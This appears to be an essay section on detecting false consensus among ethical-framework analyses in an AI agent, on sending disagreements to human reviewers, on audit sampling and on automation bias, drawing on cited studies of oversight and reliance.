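### When agreement is real

One objection is that frameworks often agree because the case is easy. Any serious ethical theory would favor filling an open appointment over leaving it empty, and most of a scheduling agent's decisions are about as uncontroversial. Even with seven different models, the evaluators in Sela's child welfare debates chose the same policy 32 times out of 35. That policy offered families far more support than the alternatives, so the choice may have been easy from every perspective.

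The reply is right about most decisions, but easy cases don't explain everything. Kohli grouped questions by how much the 100 people had disagreed about them. This measure of difficulty explained only 6.8 percent of the gap between the nine models' accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5 percent with a finer grouping. The true share could be larger, because questions that people find easy may still be hard for models.

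The overall agreement rate can't show how well a check detects real conflicts. Suppose the frameworks conflict in 100 of every 1,000 decisions. A perfect check would flag those 100. A check that detects 55 percent of conflicts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other decisions would flag 55 of the 100, plus 45 of the other 900, which also makes 100. Both checks would report 90 percent agreement, but the second would miss 45 real conflicts.

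How much this matters depends on how common real conflicts are:

| Real conflicts per 1,000 decisions | Conflicts missed | Decisions accepted | Share of accepted decisions that are false consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 940 | 1% |
| 100 | 45 | 900 | 5% |
| 500 | 225 | 700 | 32% |

The same check could therefore be tolerable at an appointment desk and useless for an ethics committee, which sees mostly hard cases.

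The tests separate easy cases from false consensus because the rankings respond differently in each when the facts change. The designer can take a routine decision on which all three rankings agree and add a conflict, for instance by making a comforting lie useful and undetectable. If the original agreement was real, the consequentialist ranking should now differ from the other two. If all three still agree, their agreement on the original case was weak evidence, even if the decision was correct.

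## Sending disagreements to human reviewers

A flag shows that the rankings differ, but not why they differ. There are three common reasons, and each calls for a different response.

- **The frameworks really conflict.** In the hospital case, consequentialism favors the comforting lie and the other two frameworks favor the truth. Somebody with the authority to do so has to make a moral decision.
- **An analysis is unfaithful.** The contractualist analysis might rank the lie first because it added up small complaints. The remedy is to correct the instructions and run the analysis again. A manager who tried to settle this case would be deciding a dispute that doesn't exist.
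- **A fact is unclear.** One analysis might assume that the patient will never discover the lie, while another assumes that they probably will. The remedy is to get a better estimate and rank the options again.

It makes sense to check the facts first, then the analyses, and to treat the case as a moral conflict only if the disagreement remains.

### How many cases reviewers get

Suppose a group of hospitals makes 10,000 such decisions a day, and the frameworks truly conflict in 300 of them. The check catches 80 percent of these conflicts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,700 decisions. The second column shows the results if false consensus halves the detection rate.

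| | 80% detection | 40% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Real conflicts flagged | 240 | 120 |
| False alarms | 485 | 485 |
| Total sent to reviewers | 725 | 605 |
| Share of flags that are real conflicts | 33% | 20% |
| Real conflicts missed | 60 | 180 |

The worse check leaves reviewers with a shorter queue, so a manager who looked only at their workload would think the check had improved, even though it now misses three times as many conflicts.

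At five minutes per case, reviewing 725 flags a day takes about 60 hours, the work of eight full-time reviewers. Two-thirds of that time goes to false alarms. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5 to 2 percent would save 24 hours of review time a day without missing any more conflicts.

False alarms can also make reviewers careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected the actions of a coding agent. One request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers stopped it. About 17 percent stopped it when it came early in a session, and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so the study may exaggerate the problem.

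In ordinary use, people approved 97 percent of requests to run a single command but rejected 39 percent of the plans that the agent proposed. A moral flag is probably more like a plan than a single command. Still, each of the eight reviewers would get about 90 flags a day, most of them false alarms, and could easily start approving them by habit. Grouping similar cases would help. If forty flags a day concern whether staff may tell patients a comforting falsehood, the hospital can decide the question once and make that decision a rule.

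### Reviewing decisions that nobody flagged

The missed conflicts are all among the unflagged decisions, so reviewing only the flagged ones can't reveal how many there are. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test algorithms that search patient records for a disease. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) proposes reviewing every case the algorithm selects and a random sample of the rest.

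The hospitals could add 100 random unflagged decisions to each day's reviews. With the better check, five days produce 46,375 unflagged decisions, and reviewers look at 500 of them, so each reviewed decision represents 92.75 unflagged ones. If reviewers find 3 missed conflicts, the estimated total is 3 × 92.75 = 278. They have confirmed 1,200 conflicts among the flags, so the estimated detection rate is 1,200 / (1,200 + 278) = 81 percent. Tang and colleagues' method gives a 95 percent interval of 58 to 93 percent.

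With the worse check, the same sample would contain about 10 missed conflicts. The estimated detection rate would be 39 percent, with an interval of 26 to 54 percent. Even with such a wide interval, a week of auditing would probably reveal the false consensus.

The weighting is essential because pooling all the reviewed cases without it would give 1,200 conflicts caught and 3 missed, a misleading detection rate of 99.8 percent.

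Lawyers use a similar audit, called an elusion test, to estimate how many relevant documents a search has missed. Hunton's *Don't be afraid of the known unknown* describes a court that found an elusion test reasonable. Rare misses are hard to count, though. ACEDS's *There is no one-size-fits-all sample size appropriate for TAR validation* gives an example in which reviewers find 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 discarded documents. That result is consistent with anywhere from 60 to 810 relevant documents in the whole discarded pile.

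Audit results can also automatically adjust which decisions people review. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) study systems that give each decision a confidence score. People review every decision below a threshold and spot-check the others at random. Suppose the aim is to leave at most 20 percent of conflicts unreviewed, and each decision above the threshold has a 5 percent chance of a spot check. When a spot check finds a conflict, the threshold rises by (1 − 0.05 − 0.2) / 0.05 = 15 steps. When reviewers find a conflict below the threshold, the threshold falls by 0.2 steps. The spot check moves the threshold further because it represents twenty decisions.

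Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of unreviewed errors approaches the target, whatever pattern the errors follow, as long as errors keep occurring at a steady rate. The method can still require a lot of reviewing. If the score is unrelated to where the conflicts are, reviewers have to look at about 80 percent of all decisions to catch 80 percent of the conflicts.

Auditors should rank the options under each framework before they see the model's analyses. In a case of false consensus, those analyses all support the same option, and reading them first could persuade auditors that the frameworks agree. Auditors only have to decide whether the frameworks conflict, not which one is right.

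Sampling has limits even when the statistics are sound. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor, points out that a sampled decision may already have done harm by the time someone reviews it. People whose cases aren't in the sample may never learn of a mistake. The paper suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high, which is compatible with the calculation above as long as each case gets the right weight.

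### What reviewers should see

Three complete analyses are too much to read in five minutes. A short display can identify the contested pair of options, each framework's decisive reason and the fact that would change a ranking. For the hospital manager, it might look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Contested pair | B (tell the other patient the truth) or C (blame a system fault) |
| Already agreed | All three first choices give the slot to the sicker patient |
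| Consequentialism: C | The false story causes less distress, and nobody will discover it |
| Deontology: B | Lying to a patient is forbidden |
| Contractualism: B | The other patient could reasonably object to being deceived |
| Fact that would change a ranking | If the chance of discovery is above 2 percent, consequentialism also favors B |
| Deadline | When the office closes for the holiday |

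The line about discovery may be the most useful. If the manager knows that patients often ask the technical staff about system faults, the theories no longer conflict and nobody has to choose between them.

The program should probably show the facts and options first and ask the manager to record a choice before revealing the analyses. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when they had to decide before seeing it. Deciding first takes longer, so a hospital might reserve this step for serious cases and audits.

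The EDPS paper also recommends giving reviewers a confidence score, which could mislead them in moral cases. *Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models on trolley problems and found that confidence varied more between models than within any one moral dimension. A high score may therefore reflect the choice of model more than how clear the case is. The number of repeated runs that produced the same ranking is easier to interpret, though it has the weaknesses described earlier.

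### Two systems that report disagreement

Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, presents ADEPT, which stages debates between copies of OpenAI's o3 model that play different ethical theorists or stakeholders. In the test case, 58 patients need ventilators and only 32 are available. The panel must choose one of four rules:

1. Give ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, reassess every 48 hours, and reassign the ventilator if a patient gets much worse.
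2. Rank patients by prognosis, and settle ties with a lottery that slightly favors deprived areas and health workers.
3. Allocate once by prognosis, and never take a ventilator away for another patient's sake.
4. Follow the first rule, but give essential workers extra points.

Each of the six panelists makes an opening statement, responds to the others and votes in secret. Zohny ran the debate twice, replacing two of the panelists the second time.

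| Panelist | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassign | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassign | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | Allocate once |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | (replaced) |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | (replaced) |
| Deontologist | (absent) | Allocate once |
| Legal adviser | (absent) | Lottery |

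The lottery won by four votes to two both times, but only the disability-rights advocate supported it in both debates. The first majority emphasized care, equity and the wrongness of taking a ventilator from a living patient, while the second relied more on the law and public trust. The first minority would have reassigned ventilators, and the second would have ruled out reassignment. A hospital board that saw only the vote totals would not see these differences.

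Zohny writes that the new members changed the final positions of all four continuing panelists, but only three changed sides in the vote. The new members may not have caused those changes, because Zohny ran each panel only once and the same panel might have voted differently on a second run. The consequentialist switched after adding the costs of lawsuits and lost trust, without explaining where the figures came from. Some panelists cited studies inaccurately. The model may also lean towards moderate-sounding options such as the lottery, which would make the matching result another case of false consensus.

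In the Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny describes ADEPT as a laboratory for moral reasoning that isn't meant to deliver the correct answer. A reviewer could use it as a laboratory by reading the log to see which argument persuaded the nurse.

KITA AI, a system for policymakers, doesn't need a winner at all. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, treat a failure to converge as a result worth reporting. The system works in three stages:

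1. A language model lists the people a policy would affect and gives each simulated participant a demographic identity and a value system.
2. The participants debate. Every objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an objection that nobody answers counts as conceded.
3. The system reports on the surviving proposals under several value systems, such as a philosophical tradition or the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

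The quoted objections would be useful in an agreement check because a reviewer could see exactly which claim is disputed under a framework. The rule that unanswered objections count as concessions is riskier, because a model might overlook an objection and the record would then show a concession that the framework doesn't support. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that KITA AI isn't a decision procedure and that experts need to interpret its output. They report no test of whether it helps policymakers make better decisions.

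### How easily AI sways reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. It can make people follow bad advice or overlook problems that the system didn't flag. The second effect is a particular danger here because staff may assume that an unflagged decision is morally safe.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. If overruling the agent requires a written explanation and accepting its choice takes one click, reviewers will probably overrule it less often than they should.

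Hiring experiments show a stronger effect. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that people showed little bias when they chose candidates unaided but followed a severely biased AI's picks about 90 percent of the time. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) adds that an AI's bias can sway people even when they think its recommendations are poor.

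Professionals may be less prone to automation bias on familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all used experts on tasks that matched their jobs, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. But when the EU Policy Lab (2025) had human-resources and banking professionals make hiring and lending decisions, they were just as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one.

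Showing reviewers an AI's reasons can make them more likely to accept its mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI's answer and sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But when the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, physicians who thought none of the sources supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought a source did. The numbers are small, and physicians whom the AI had already persuaded may have been readier to see support in its sources. Even so, a plausible reason shown beside an unfaithful framework analysis could have the same effect on a hospital manager.

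People may follow moral advice even when it comes without a reason. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave 1,269 people the footbridge case along with advice for or against pushing the man. When the advice came from ChatGPT with an argument, 70 percent of those advised to push thought it right, compared with 27 percent of those advised against it. Without the argument, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. Advice attributed to a human moral advisor had much the same effect. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice that gets them out of a dilemma. These results are a good reason not to show reviewers any recommendation, including the combined ranking used as a fallback.

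Repeated exposure to a model's moral arguments may change the reviewers' own views. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a model that argued either as a deontologist or as a utilitarian. The participants' judgments moved towards the model's theory and were still closer to it two weeks later. The follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas, so some people may have been remembering the earlier discussion. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a similar result with 53 people, who didn't notice that the chatbot was trying to influence them. An agreement check presents opposing analyses, whose effects might cancel out, but neither experiment tested that.

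Initial distrust of AI doesn't offer much protection against being swayed by its advice. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 72.6 percent of choices favored a human expert's ethical advice over ChatGPT's before people had seen either. The figure was 53.2 percent among people who had read both with the sources labeled. Liu and Moore found, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, that people were more willing to act on an AI's moral verdict when it fitted their existing beliefs, so a manager reviewing a disagreement might adopt whichever analysis sounds most familiar.

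Planted cases can show whether reviewers are still paying attention. Airport scanners sometimes insert an image of a fictional weapon and then show the screener whether they caught it, a practice the EDPS paper recommends as a model. A hospital could similarly plant cases where the frameworks are known to conflict, as well as deliberately unfaithful analyses.

### Who decides, and what happens in the meantime

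A doctor can settle how much pain a delay will cause, and someone trained in ethics can say whether an analysis follows its theory. Neither has special authority to decide whether a hospital may lie to its patients. Whoever is responsible for the hospital's policy should decide that, preferably with advice from patients. A scheduling manager can then apply the policy to individual cases.

The reviewer needs real power to overrule the system. The EDPS paper describes a Polish employment service whose staff could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers. But they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged overrides. Reviewers may also have the wrong incentives. In the experiment with human-resources and banking staff, participants tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A manager whose department made the booking error has a reason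 to prefer the story about a system fault, so someone else should review that case.

While the flag is waiting, the agent should do whatever keeps the most options open. It could place a temporary hold on the slot and tell both patients that the time isn't final. Urgent cases should go to the front of the queue. If the eight reviewers can handle only 600 of the day's 725 flags, any of the remaining 125 that expire overnight get the default action without a human decision. The hospital should count these separately, or its records will make it look as if people reviewed every conflict.

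Sometimes no neutral default exists. In the transmitter room case, waiting for a reviewer leaves Jones in pain until the match is nearly over, the outcome the utilitarian recommended and the contractualist rejected. Delay can also determine who gets a ventilator. In such cases, "wait for a reviewer" should be listed as an option, with its own consequences and deadline, so that it can be ranked under each framework like any other. If the frameworks disagree about waiting, the hospital needs a default chosen in advance.

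People may not excuse a machine for failing to act. *Robots in the moral loop* describes earlier findings that observers blame humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful inaction. A hospital that always chooses to wait should expect to defend that choice, though blame doesn't prove wrongdoing.

### If the reviewers disagree too

One objection is that human reviewers have the same moral disagreements as the frameworks. If each manager has a 70 percent chance of choosing the truth over the lie, two managers would give different answers 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of the time, so what a patient hears would depend on who was on duty. Sending the case to a person seems to hide the disagreement and make the outcome arbitrary.

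The reply is that review provides accountability even when it can't provide the right answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behavior be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A patient who learns about the lie can then ask that person for an explanation, appeal the decision and perhaps get the policy changed. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, also connects human oversight with accountability, empathy and correcting bias.

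This is a good defense of review, but only if the reviewer had the time, information and authority to choose differently. Otherwise, the reviewer just gives the hospital someone to blame. The defense also doesn't excuse arbitrary differences in how patients are treated. In serious cases, two reviewers can decide separately and then compare their reasons. If they still disagree, whoever sets the policy should decide the case, and the resulting rule should apply to later patients in the same position until someone successfully challenges it.
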